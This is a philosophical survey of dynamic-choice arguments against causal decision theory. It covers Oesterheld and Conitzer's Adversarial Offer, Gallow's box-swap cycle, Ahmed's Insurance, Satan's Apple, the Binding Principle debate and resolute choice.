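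An agent who considered what it was about to do would refuse to pay $20,000 for Newcomb's two boxes, but the same reflection doesn't so easily lead the buyer to refuse this deal. If he realises that he is about to buy box 2, that box looks like a bad buy, but box 1 has at least a 0.75 chance of containing money and looks worth at least $1.25 after the price. If he realises that he is about to buy neither, each box looks worth at least that much. Some causal theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best once the agent is sure of making it, but buying box 1, buying box 2 and buying neither all fail this test.

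At 75 per cent accuracy, the buyer loses money on average, but the offer is not a Dutch book, since one buyer in four makes $2. If the seller always predicted correctly, every buyer would lose $1 and the offer would be a Dutch book by itself.

The seller can make her 25 cents without knowing more than the buyer. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's reply to the objection that she is exploiting better information, somebody else makes the prediction, fills the boxes and hands them over closed, so she knows exactly as much about the contents as the buyer does. The deal therefore meets the requirement that the bookmaker in a true Dutch book need no better information than the customer.

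Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski independently reached similar results. Armstrong described an almost identical game, in which a player tries to do something other than what a predictor expects but could leave instead. Demski built a related Dutch book against CDT.

### How good the prediction has to be

The seller can be right much less often than three times in four, a rate that may seem far-fetched. She would be right half the time just by guessing which of the two boxes the buyer will choose. Suppose that she does slightly better and is right with probability 1/2 + e, and that she changes the prize from $3 to some other amount, M.

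The buyer still gives at least one box an even chance of containing the prize, so its causal value to him is at least M/2 − $1. This is positive if M is more than $2. The seller pays out only when she is wrong, so her average profit is $1 − (1/2 − e) × M. This is positive if M is less than $2/(1 − 2e). She can therefore profit from any prize in this range:

$2 < M < $2/(1 − 2e)

With 75 per cent accuracy, e is 0.25 and the range runs from $2 to $4, with the original $3 in the middle. If the seller is right only 55 per cent of the time, e is 0.05 and the upper limit is about $2.22. She could put in $2.10, so that the buyer values one of the boxes at 5 cents or more above its price, while she makes an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or 5.5 cents, per sale. Her margin shrinks as her predictions get worse, but she can still make a profit as long as they are better than chance.

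Most people are more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, in which players also try not to do what their opponent expects but usually fall into patterns. They mention an online program that looks for such patterns. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, so it won roughly 62 per cent of the rounds that weren't ties. A seller with that accuracy could offer a prize of up to about $2.60.

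A causal decision theorist could reply that a true follower of CDT would be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer with a buyer that is a deterministic computer program. A seller with the source code can run it to see what the buyer will do, however clever the program is. The fact that someone else can read the program doesn't seem to prevent it from following CDT.

The buyer could also toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the toss, the buyer has an even chance of finding the $3 and makes an average profit of 50 cents. The Adversarial Offer therefore assumes that no such coin is available. Even if one were, it would not protect every follower of CDT, because CDT never rates tossing it strictly above choosing the best box.

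### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday

The seller might turn the buyer's average loss into a certain one by letting him undo the purchase for a small fee. The buyer would accept, because he regrets buying as soon as he has paid. But he knows the rules, and if he foresees that he will undo the purchase and lose the fee, he may not buy a box at all.

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead put the additional offer first. In the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes her prediction and fills the two boxes on Sunday, and she is due to offer them to the buyer on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She does not try to predict whether he will accept.

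```
Sunday: the seller predicts Tuesday's choice and fills the boxes

Monday
 ├─ pay to cancel the sale ................. −$0.20 for certain
 └─ refuse
      Tuesday
       ├─ buy box 1 ........................ −$0.25 on average
       ├─ buy box 2 ........................ −$0.25 on average
       └─ buy neither ...................... $0 for certain
```

A sophisticated chooser predicts on Monday what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that he will follow CDT and buy one of the boxes, although he may not know which. Whichever box he buys, the seller will probably have foreseen it, so the chooser has only a 0.25 chance of finding $3. He pays the 20 cents on Monday because he expects to lose 25 cents if he refuses the offer.

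He could have avoided any loss by refusing both offers. Unlike the buyer in the original version, he has no chance of coming out ahead, since he has paid 20 cents for the cancellation and gets no box. The seller is sure to profit no matter how accurate her prediction was. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a diachronic Dutch book, meaning one spread over time.

The buyer uses the causal formula on both days but gets very different values for buying a box. Suppose he is certain that the seller predicted either box 1 or box 2, and thinks the two equally likely. On Monday, he reasons that if she predicted box 1, there is a 0.75 chance that he will buy box 1 and lose $1, and a 0.25 chance that he will buy box 2 and gain $2, for an average of −$0.25. The same holds if she predicted box 2, so refusing Monday's offer is worth −$0.25.

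On Tuesday, he considers buying box 1. He loses $1 if she predicted this and gains $2 if she predicted box 2. The two predictions are equally likely, so his expected gain is $0.50.

The buyer's beliefs about what the boxes contain are the same on both days. On Monday, his purchase is a future event that the seller has probably foreseen, so he takes into account the correlation between the purchase and the seller's prediction. On Tuesday, the purchase is the act he is evaluating, so he ignores that correlation and considers what each box would bring him given the contents he thinks likely.

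Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute the disagreement entirely to CDT's different treatment of present and future choices. Nothing needs to happen between the two days to cause it. The seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so the buyer has no influence over them on either day, whereas the agent in the three-day version of Newcomb's problem lost its influence over the opaque box between Monday and Wednesday.

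The buyer pays on Monday, but the seller can exploit him because he follows CDT on Tuesday. Anyone who expected to buy a box on Tuesday would have reason to pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a buyer who follows EDT on Monday and knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday. He pays too, because the 20-cent fee is less than the 25 cents he expects to lose on Tuesday. A buyer who expected to choose neither box would have no loss to insure against.

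The seller hopes the buyer refuses to pay, because she then expects to make 25 cents on Tuesday instead of 20 cents on Monday. In that sense, her offer does him a favour, and it is the best one available to someone who is going to follow CDT.

The argument assumes that the buyer can't bind himself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. If he could, he would commit to buying neither box instead of paying to cancel, which would leave him 20 cents better off. The argument also assumes that he has no coin on Tuesday whose outcome the seller can't predict, and that he knows on Monday about the coming offer and all its rules. These assumptions are much less demanding than those behind Satan's Apple, because the buyer makes at most two choices and doesn't need to be certain that the first has no influence on the second. Even if refusing on Monday slightly affected which box he chose on Tuesday, he would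 still lose 25 cents on average as long as the seller's accuracy stayed the same.

### Thirty-five dollars instead of forty

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* (2021) presents a similar choice, called Two Rooms, in which the agent receives money and never pays any. She gets $35 if she enters Room 1. If she enters Room 2, she may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes, A and B. If a reliable predictor foresaw that she would take A, then B contains $100 and A is empty. If he foresaw that she would take B, then A contains $100 and B is empty. If he foresaw that she would take the envelope, each box contains $50. The choice in Room 2 comes from an earlier paper by Spencer and Ian Wells, who called it the Frustrater.

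Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, the causal values of A and B add up to $100. At least one of them is therefore worth $50 or more to her, which is better than the envelope. A follower of CDT in Room 2 takes a box, and the box is probably empty. Suppose that she gives a 0.4 chance to A holding the $100, the same chance to B, and a 0.2 chance to an even split. Suppose too that if one box holds all the money, she has a 0.2 chance of taking it. Before she chooses a room, Room 2 is worth:

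0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26

She enters Room 1 and takes the $35. She knows that the other room has an envelope with $40 in it and that she will leave it there.

Her loss is less striking than that of the buyer who pays to cancel, since she ends up richer than she started. Spencer argues that a perfectly rational agent would always prefer a choice in which some option is certain to give her $40 to one in which every option gives her $35, and he rests his case on this rather than on the $5 she missed. A follower of CDT prefers the second choice because she has to protect herself from what she would do in Room 2, and Spencer thinks a rational agent never needs that kind of protection.

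### Three boxes and a $60 swap

The buyer's reasoning in the Adversarial Offer keeps shifting, because each box gets less attractive as he becomes more confident of buying it. A defender of CDT might say that he loses money because he has to choose before he has settled on anything. *Escaping the Cycle* (Gallow 2021) describes a costly trade that looks good to a follower of CDT whether he expects to accept or refuse it.

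In Gallow's Utility Cycle, an agent may take one of three closed boxes, A, B and C. A predictor has left nothing in the box he expects the agent to take. He has put $100 in the next one along, and a bill for $100, which the agent would have to pay, in the one after that. (The order runs in a circle, so A comes after C.)

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | +$100 |
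| Take B | +$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |

In the version with switching, the agent first picks a box and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. If he picks A, he can switch to B but not to C, and similarly for the others. The prediction is about the box he ends up with.

In a comment on Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021), Gallow simplifies the case by making the predictor infallible. If the agent has picked A, he can no longer end up with C, so the predictor must have foreseen A or B.

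| | Predicted A | Predicted B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | $0 | −$100 |
| Pay $60 and take B | +$40 | −$60 |

Let x be the agent's probability that he will keep A, which is also his probability that the predictor foresaw it. The causal expected utility of keeping A is 100x − 100 dollars, and that of swapping for B is 100x − 60 dollars. Swapping is better by $40 whatever x is, because B is worth $100 more than A in both columns and costs him only $60.

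He pays, and because the predictor is infallible, B is empty and he loses $60. If he had kept A, A would have been empty, and he would have lost nothing. As in Newcomb's problem, the act that is better in both columns is also evidence that he is in the worse column.

Unlike a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, he could have had the same box for less. He could have taken B at the start and kept it, which would have left him $60 better off than taking A and swapping, whatever B contained. Any plan that includes a swap is worse in the same way than picking the final box at the start.

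Knowing about the swap in advance doesn't help him, because he would pay to exchange whichever of the three boxes he started with. If he starts with B, he will pay $60 to exchange it for C, and if he starts with C, he will pay $60 for A.

In Gallow's original version, the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, and each of the two possible mistakes has a 10 per cent chance. Swapping then looks better by only $10. Consider the agent who holds A again. There is a 0.1 chance that the predictor wrongly foresaw C, in which case A contains $100 and B contains the bill, so that B is worth $200 less. In all other cases, B is worth $100 more. The average advantage of B is therefore:

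0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70

After the $60 fee, this leaves $10. By an observer's calculation, the box he gets has an 80 per cent chance of being empty and equal chances of containing $100 or the bill, so it is worth nothing on average. Since he pays $60 for it, he loses $60 on average each time he plays. He might make a profit on a single occasion, but he would always have made $60 more by taking the same box at the start.

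In a more elaborate version, the agent pays just to be offered his options in a different order. Gallow first lets him choose whether to pay $60. If he doesn't pay, he can either take A or go on to choose between B and C. If he pays, he can either take B or go on to choose between A and C. When only two boxes are left, a follower of CDT prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, for the same reason he wanted to swap.

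Now he works backwards. If he doesn't pay and turns down A, he will choose C over B. He prefers A to C, so he would take A. If he pays and turns down B, he will choose A over C. He prefers B to A, so he would take B. He is therefore choosing between A for nothing and B for $60, and B looks better by more than $60. He pays, although he could have got B for nothing by turning down A and then turning down C.

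These pairwise preferences are cyclic, like Alex's preferences among the computers. Alex's cycle was part of what he wanted, whereas the agent with the three boxes wants only money and values each extra dollar equally. His preferences are cyclic because taking a box off the menu changes what the predictor is likely to have foreseen.

The only part of CDT that Gallow needs for these results is the rule that an agent choosing between two options must take the one that has the higher causal expected utility whichever he is going to choose. At the swap, the same option has the higher causal expected utility for an agent who is sure that he will keep his box and for one who is sure that he will exchange it. The revised causal theory that Gallow himself defends also tells the agent to pay.

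### Betting on the prediction

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, combines Newcomb's problem with a bet. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, by Schwarz, discusses a version called Newcomb Insurance, from Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box. Before opening it, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. He wins $25 or loses $75 if he bets that it was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if he bets that it was wrong.

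The agent can be sure of $75 by taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong. If the predictor foresaw one box, the agent gets $100 from the box and loses $25 on the bet. If not, the box is empty and he wins $75 on the bet. He can also be sure of $25 by taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was right. A follower of CDT who thinks the predictor probably expected him to take both will end up with the $25.

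Spencer changes the amounts so that this agent loses money. In his version, called Ahmed's Insurance, the transparent box contains $10. The opaque box contains $50 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take one box, and a debt of $50 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take two. The bets are the same as before.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that he was right | $75 | −$125 |
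| One box, bet that he was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Two boxes, bet that he was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

The second row offers a certain gain of $25, and the third a certain loss of $15. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. By the time the agent bets, he has already chosen his boxes and knows that the predictor probably foresaw his choice. Betting that the prediction was right is then worth $15 on average, and betting that it was wrong is worth −$15. He therefore bets that it was right, whichever boxes he chose, and he can see from the start that he will.

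When he chooses the boxes, he is therefore comparing the first row with the third. Let p be his probability that the predictor foresaw one box. Taking one box is worth:

p × $75 − (1 − p) × $125 = 200p − 125 dollars

Taking both boxes is worth −$15, which is better than taking one box if p is below 0.55. If p is 0.5, for instance, taking one box is worth −$25, so he takes both, bets that the predictor was right, and is certain to lose $15.

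Unlike the result of the $60 swap, this result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If p is above 0.55, he takes one box, and by the time he bets, he expects to make $55 on average. Further reflection tends to strengthen his initial preference. If he leans towards taking both boxes, he becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw this, so p falls and taking one box looks even worse. Some followers of CDT will therefore do well in Ahmed's Insurance, while others with the same values and the same opinion of the predictor will take a guaranteed loss.

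Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, attributes guaranteed losses like this to how CDT treats the evidence an act provides. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it. A follower of CDT ignores this evidence when deciding which boxes to take, but relies on it when betting afterwards. Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong to give agents a special perspective on the acts they are considering, from which they ignore connections any observer can see.

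Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* (2021) compares the $60 swap with Psycho Insurance, another of Ahmed's cases. In both, a plan is acceptable when the agent considers it as a whole, but once he has carried out the first stage, CDT no longer allows him to carry out the rest. With the three boxes, that plan is to pick any box and keep it.

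## The view that the loss is no fault of the decision rule

Eve, the buyer and the agent with the three boxes all follow CDT and all end up worse off than they needed to be. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists themselves, don't blame CDT for Eve's loss in Satan's Apple. They hold that she chooses rationally at every piece and loses the Garden only because she can't bind herself.

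### Looking for Eve's mistake

Anyone who thinks Eve was irrational should be able to say which piece she was irrational to take. But refusing any one piece would have been a small loss to her and would not have kept her in the Garden.

He could reply that no single choice was wrong but that the series was. He then needs a norm that applies only to whole series, such as "don't take infinitely many pieces". Arntzenius and colleagues reject norms of this kind because they would have no motivational force. People face one decision at a time, and this norm gives Eve no guidance about piece 37, since whether she breaks it doesn't depend on that piece. In their view, if all of someone's choices are rational, decision theory has nothing to criticize. (They acknowledge that others accept such norms, and mention an analysis of this kind that Robert Stalnaker gave in 1999.)

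A mistake is even harder to find in their story of the advisors in cubicles. Nobody can accuse the advisors of selfishness, weak will or forgetting a plan, because each makes only one decision, for Eve's sake. They lack a way to coordinate, such as a meeting where they could agree on a list and make it final. Under the no-influence assumption, Eve can't affect her later choices, just as advisor 37 can't affect advisor 38's. Binding would let her fix her choices together in advance, as the meeting would let the advisors fix theirs.

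One could avoid the conclusion more easily by restricting decision theory to finite cases, or by tightening the meaning of "rational" until Eve no longer qualifies. Arntzenius and colleagues consider both ad hoc, and would accept the first only as a last resort. They don't regard the inability to bind oneself as a defect of rationality, though they think a rational person would be glad to have the ability.

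### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalizes this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle, which holds that a counterintuitive result of a decision theory does not count against the theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't state the principle in their paper, but they confirmed to him that it expresses their position.

Adam Elga pointed out that the principle needs a restriction. A rule could require people to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. Its terrible requirement would apply only to people who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse the rule for that reason. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose requirements depend only on the agent's current probabilities, utilities and available acts.

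Even with this restriction, the principle would excuse a good deal. One example is Richter's traveller in the desert. In Meacham's version, he starts halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, five hours before nightfall. Jackals will eat him if he is still outside a city by then. He goes back and forth for four hours, and then walks to the nearer city. Meacham adds a chance that each step will be followed by involuntary ones in random directions, so that a step towards Aleppo does make him more likely to end up there. The traveller foresees the wasted hours and can't prevent them. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city, walk there and spend the evening in a tavern.

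The principle would also help CDT pass a test that Brian Skyrms proposed in 1982. Choosing a decision rule is itself a decision, so one can ask whether a rule would recommend itself. If Eve asks this before the first offer, following CDT is worth −9 to her by causal standards, while following some rule that has her take exactly the first hundred pieces is worth almost 1. CDT therefore recommends a different rule. But if Eve can bind herself, following CDT is as good as following any other rule, so CDT passes the test. The principle doesn't rescue CDT in every case, since binding is no help in Newcomb's problem if the prediction comes before the agent's birth.

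### Meacham's objections

Meacham rejects the principle, mainly because he thinks that giving Eve the power to bind herself changes the problem. She then has many more acts to choose from, and CDT's good advice about those acts doesn't make its advice any better when she lacks them. Someone who objects that CDT leads Eve to disaster learns only that it would not do so in a different situation.

He supports this by comparing the principle with an older defence of CDT. A mixed act leaves the choice to chance, as when the man in Damascus tosses a coin to decide whether to ride to Aleppo. Some causal decision theorists have appealed to mixed acts because they tend to remove the instability in such cases. One could defend CDT with a "Mixed Acts Principle", on which a bad result doesn't count against a decision rule if it arises only for agents who have no mixed acts available.

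Few would find this persuasive. The man in the original story is almost certain to die because Death predicts so well. With a coin that Death can't predict, he would have an even chance of surviving. He is better off with the coin, but that doesn't settle what he should do without one. As Meacham points out, omniscience would be useful too, yet we still count it against a rule if it gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

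Meacham thinks that both principles get their appeal from a more modest claim based on "ought implies can". If no decision rule can avoid a certain bad result without binding, then failing to avoid it doesn't count against any particular rule. Meacham accepts this claim, but it doesn't protect CDT, because Eve would stay in the Garden without binding if she followed certain other rules. One of these is his own, on which agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do.

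A defender can answer that comparing Eve's situation with a different one is a legitimate way to find out what went wrong. If Eve keeps her beliefs, values and decision rule but gains the power to bind herself, she avoids the disaster. But she also avoids it if her abilities stay the same and her rule changes. These comparisons show that the rule and her inability to bind herself produce the disaster together, and they give no reason to blame only the inability.

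The defender has a better reply to the point about other rules, which is that any rule that keeps Eve in the Garden must permit her, at some piece, to refuse something that would make her better off whatever else she did. Arntzenius and colleagues consider that verdict plainly wrong. Meacham claims only that the ruin is a demerit of CDT, and allows that some form of standard decision theory may still be the best overall. The remaining dispute is whether a bad series of choices counts against a decision rule that recommends the right choice at every step.

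### The same excuse for vague probabilities

If Eve can use the excuse that she couldn't commit herself, so can others. Some philosophers think that when the evidence is vague, a person's confidence in a claim can be a range of numbers rather than a single one. Elga argued against this view in 2010 with two bets on a claim H, offered one right after the other.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
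| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

If p is the probability of H, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars. Bet A is favourable if p is below 0.6, and bet B if p is above 0.4, so someone who assigns H a single probability always accepts at least one. For someone whose confidence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, neither bet is clearly good or bad. A permissive rule allows her to refuse each bet, and if she refuses both, she passes up a sure $5.

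If she could bind herself at the start, she could rule out refusing both bets. By the Binding Principle, her missing the $5 would then not count against the permissive rule, and Elga's argument would fail. Her excuse is weaker than Eve's in one respect. CDT requires Eve to take every piece, whereas the permissive rule also allows this person to accept both bets, so she can get her $5 without binding herself or breaking the rule.

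Even if she uses foresight, accepting bet A isn't better in every case. Refusing A could leave her with nothing, but if she accepts A and then refuses B, she loses $10 if H is true. Elga objects to having the rule require her to accept B once she has refused A. If she cares only about money, her earlier refusal doesn't affect what she stands to win or lose on B, so the rule would require her to treat the same bet differently because of something that no longer matters to her. A follower of CDT has the same complaint about Eve's plan to stop after a million pieces. It is hard to see how someone could accept the complaint in one case and reject it in the other.

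### Today's decision and tomorrow's

So far, the support for the claim that only single choices can be rational or irrational has been that no one has found Eve's mistake. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues for this claim from an account of what an agent's options are.

Hedden imagines a hiker who comes to a creek swollen with melted snow. She is able to wade across but seriously doubts that she can. He thinks it would be wrong to say that she rationally ought to cross, since she is in no position to know that she can. He concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do. What her options are must also depend only on her beliefs and desires. Two hikers in exactly the same state of mind should get the same advice, even if only one of them is strong enough to cross.

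Unlike crossing the creek, deciding to cross it passes these tests, because either hiker can make that decision. Hedden therefore holds that a person's options at any moment are the decisions she can make at that moment. Eve can decide now to take a million pieces and then stop, but stopping is not one of her present options. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the series of choices was irrational apart from the decisions that led to it.

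He tests this on a story adapted from Derek Parfit. A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist, knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age, and will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60, he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he does both, the donations cancel out and he wastes the money. At both ages he would rather keep the full $100,000 than make both donations. But at 20 he prefers to sign, whatever he will do later, and at 60 he prefers to give to the right, whatever he did before, so he does both and wastes the money.

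Hedden rejects the argument that the nobleman's preferences must be irrational because they force him either to skip a donation he ought to make or to make a pair of donations he ought not to make. He replies that "ought" doesn't apply to the pair. Whether the nobleman did anything irrational depends on what he believed when he made each decision. If he was sure at 20 that he would carry out whatever he decided, he should have decided to give to the left and never to the right, and leaving the later donation open was a mistake. If he thought his decision would have no effect on what he did at 60, he could waste the money without making a single irrational decision. Eve is in this second position under the no-influence assumption.

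Hedden compares the nobleman at 20 and at 60 to the two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if neither had. We don't usually conclude that the pair was irrational. Hedden sees no reason to judge the earlier and later selves of one person differently from the two prisoners.

He notes that someone could instead hold that rationality requires the ability to bind oneself, and cites work by Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard on how intentions guide later actions. Eve would then be irrational after all, but her preferences would still not be at fault.

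### Selves who share a goal

Gallow gives a similar defence of the agent who pays $60 to swap boxes. He admits that exploitable behaviour and long-run poverty look damning, but encourages causal decision theorists to see them as a tragedy of the commons within one person. In the usual version, each herder on a shared pasture gains by adding another cow, and together they ruin the grass. As Schwarz explains the argument, the stages of a person's life are like separate agents, so their ending up badly off together needn't show that any of them chose irrationally.

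Schwarz agrees with this as a general point but doesn't think it fits the case. Herders ruin the pasture because each gets all the profit from his own cow and bears only part of the damage. If they all cared only about the total good of the community, he argues, no tragedy could arise. The agent with the three boxes is like these community-minded herders, since at both stages he wants only to maximise his total winnings.

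The proof of this for two selves is short. Suppose that each can accept or refuse an offer, that they rank the outcomes the same way, and that each does better by accepting, whether the other accepts or refuses. If only the later self accepts, the outcome is better by their shared ranking than if both refuse. If the earlier self accepts too, the outcome is better still. Both accepting is therefore better than both refusing, so there is no tragedy. The proof doesn't apply to the nobleman because his ranking changes between 20 and 60.

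The proof works for any finite number of selves, but it fails for Eve's advisors, because there are infinitely many of them. They share a goal too, and each does better by taking his piece. But changing their choices one at a time never gets from "nobody takes a piece" to "everybody does", so the improvement at each step doesn't show that it is good for everybody to take one. Schwarz's claim is therefore too strong for infinite cases, but it holds for Gallow's agent, who makes only two choices.

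The proof also assumes that the selves agree on what each combination of choices is worth, but they may not when a predictor is involved. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a version of the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out in which the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the 20 cents. The couple have the same beliefs, follow the same decision theory and share a bank account. She pays because she expects him to lose 25 cents if he gets the chance to buy a box, but he would buy one on Tuesday because he would expect to gain at least 50 cents. Unlike the herders, neither wants to gain at the other's expense. They lose money because they disagree about what the purchase is worth to their shared account, even though they have the same information about the boxes.

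Schwarz explains the $60 swap differently, and thinks it is closer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor expects a follower of CDT to pick box A and swap it for B. She then puts the $100 bill in A and leaves B empty. If she expects a follower of EDT to pick A and keep it, she leaves A empty and puts the $100 in B. Both people pick A, but only the follower of CDT ends up in debt. Schwarz thinks the game favours the follower of EDT, though more subtly than Newcomb's problem does, because the three boxes contain the same three amounts for both players. If he is right, the agent's earlier and later selves are not to blame for failing to cooperate.

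### The two verdicts on one purchase

A causal decision theorist could also say that it is unfair to demand the same verdict at different times. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this for Newcomb's problem, where a commitment to take one box is useful only before the prediction. They point out that EDT's verdicts can also change over time. If both boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT would pay in advance to commit to taking one box, but would take both once she had seen the contents, because her choice would then no longer be evidence of what is in the boxes.

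In each of these cases, the verdict changes because the predictor examines the agent or the agent sees the money. No such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday in the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, so Oesterheld and Conitzer consider CDT's inconsistency there much more serious than the one in Newcomb's problem.

A defender could answer that the buyer can only predict his purchase on Monday but can make it on Tuesday, and that this change is important. Many causal decision theorists think that an agent's own present act is special in this way. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent can explain that he no longer wants to take one box because his earlier self could influence the contents and he can't. The buyer can't explain his change of mind on Tuesday this way, because he couldn't influence the contents on Monday either.

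Binding brings out how odd this is. If the only binding on offer on Monday were to buy neither box, the buyer would take it and lose nothing. But on Meacham's definition, an agent who can bind himself can commit to any course of action, including buying box 1. Suppose that the buyer gives each box an even chance of containing the $3, and that the seller can predict a purchase just as well if the buyer has bound himself to it. By the causal formula, his options on Monday are worth:

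| Monday's choice | Causal expected utility | What an observer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to cancel the sale | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Leave Tuesday's choice open | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Bind himself to buy neither box | $0 | $0 |
| Bind himself to buy box 1 | +$0.50 | −$0.25 |

Binding himself to buy box 1 is something he does now, so he ignores what it reveals about the seller's prediction and chooses it. He no longer suffers a certain loss, but on average he does 5 cents worse than if he had paid the fee. The Binding Principle can excuse the Dutch book, because the certain loss arises only when he can't bind himself, but not the average loss, which he suffers either way.

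### How much a loss over time proves

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch book arguments. They think it would be odd to accept such arguments when they support expected utility but ignore them when they count against CDT.

Hedden's objection to judging a series of decisions has a principled limit, however. It applies only to losses spread over time, not to Dutch books made up of bets that a person would accept all at once. Even with this limit, accepting the objection means giving up arguments that philosophers have used to defend several popular principles, including the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence and the requirement that preferences not run in a circle.

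Hedden accepts that a loss over time doesn't by itself show that circular preferences are irrational, and he defends that conclusion on other grounds. He argues that Alex, who has circular preferences among three computers, would be irrational even if he never met a trader. A preference is rational only if there is more reason to want one thing than the other, and there can't be more reason to want A than B, B than C, and C than A. Hedden compares a loss over time to a symptom, which may come from various diseases or from none.

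He has some evidence that the symptom is unreliable. Philosophers have used the same kind of argument to defend a principle called Reflection, under which people should defer now to the opinions they expect to hold later. Most philosophers think Reflection has clear counterexamples. For example, someone who expects to be drunk tonight and confident that she can drive shouldn't become confident of it this afternoon, even though a bookmaker could profit from the difference between her opinions at the two times.

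Satan's Apple gives another reason for doubt. Hedden calls a series of actions tragic if the agent would at all times have preferred some other series open to her. Every series open to Eve is tragic, because none is best. If carrying out a tragic series were enough to make her irrational, she would be irrational even if she took a million pieces and stopped. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* supports the same doubt, concluding that money-pump arguments are invalid if nothing can rescue agents like Eve.

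These doubts weaken the inference from a loss to a fault, but the loss still needs an explanation. Eve's loss can be explained without faulting the rule, because she faces infinitely many choices, each unable to influence the rest. The buyer's loss comes from CDT itself, which gives the same purchase one value on Monday and another on Tuesday. The 20 cents make this conflict in his judgments easy to see, but he would have it even if he never met the seller. Schwarz sees nothing wrong with paying the 20 cents if you know that you are inclined to buy a box. On that view, any mistake lies in Tuesday's purchase.

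Oesterheld and Conitzer advise caution about cases with several choices, and think philosophers need to do more work on what follows from them. But they add that a causal decision theorist who sets these cases aside must still deal with the original Adversarial Offer. The buyer makes only one choice there, so he cannot blame the loss on a later self, and no commitment he could make now would change what is in the boxes. He can still dispute that he loses 25 cents on average, since that figure depends on the observer's way of calculating, but he then has to explain why he would accept the figure himself as soon as he had paid.

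## Rules that follow the plan one would have bound oneself to

Eve would have stayed in the Garden if she had bound herself to take only the pieces on a finite list. Defenders of CDT conclude that she lacked a useful ability. Other philosophers think she should have kept to such a list even without binding herself. On their view, an agent who can't bind itself should still do what it would have bound itself to do, so it doesn't need the ability.

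### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice as an alternative to standard expected utility theory in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) quotes his description of it as a "cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". The later self gives up the option it would have chosen alone, and in return the person gets the results of a plan that no single self could have carried out.

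Jaffray illustrates this with a case based on a well-known experiment of Daniel Ellsberg's. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone is about to toss a fair coin and then draw a ball. The agent dislikes betting on a colour when she doesn't know how many balls have it. She can settle her bet before the toss or wait until after it. (The bonuses below stand in for small amounts that Jaffray leaves unspecified.)

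| Plan | Wins $100 on | Bonus in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Settle now | heads and black, or tails and yellow | $1 |
| Wait, then bet on red | red | $0 |
| Wait, then bet on black after heads and yellow after tails | heads and black, or tails and yellow | $2 |

The last plan wins in exactly the same cases as settling now and pays $1 more. But once the coin has landed, she would rather bet on red, which she knows has a one-in-three chance, than on black or yellow with the bonus. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and settles now, because that bet also has a one-in-three chance, whatever the mixture, and brings her an extra dollar. A resolute chooser waits, bets on black or yellow as planned, and ends up $1 better off than the sophisticated chooser, however the coin and the ball turn out.

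David Gauthier's "Assure and Threaten" (1994) proposes that an agent should continue with a plan only if, as she carries it out, she still expects to do at least as well as she would have done had she never adopted it. This rules out carrying out a failed threat, because doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. The plan to take one box in the three-day version of Newcomb's problem passes the test, because it brings her $1,000,000 on Wednesday and the opaque box would have been empty without it.

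Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) relies more on habit. Someone who has formed an intention normally treats the question as settled and reopens it only if she has a reason to. Eve learns nothing from Satan's next offer that she didn't know when she made her plan, so a sensible habit of not reconsidering could lead her to stick to the plan and refuse.

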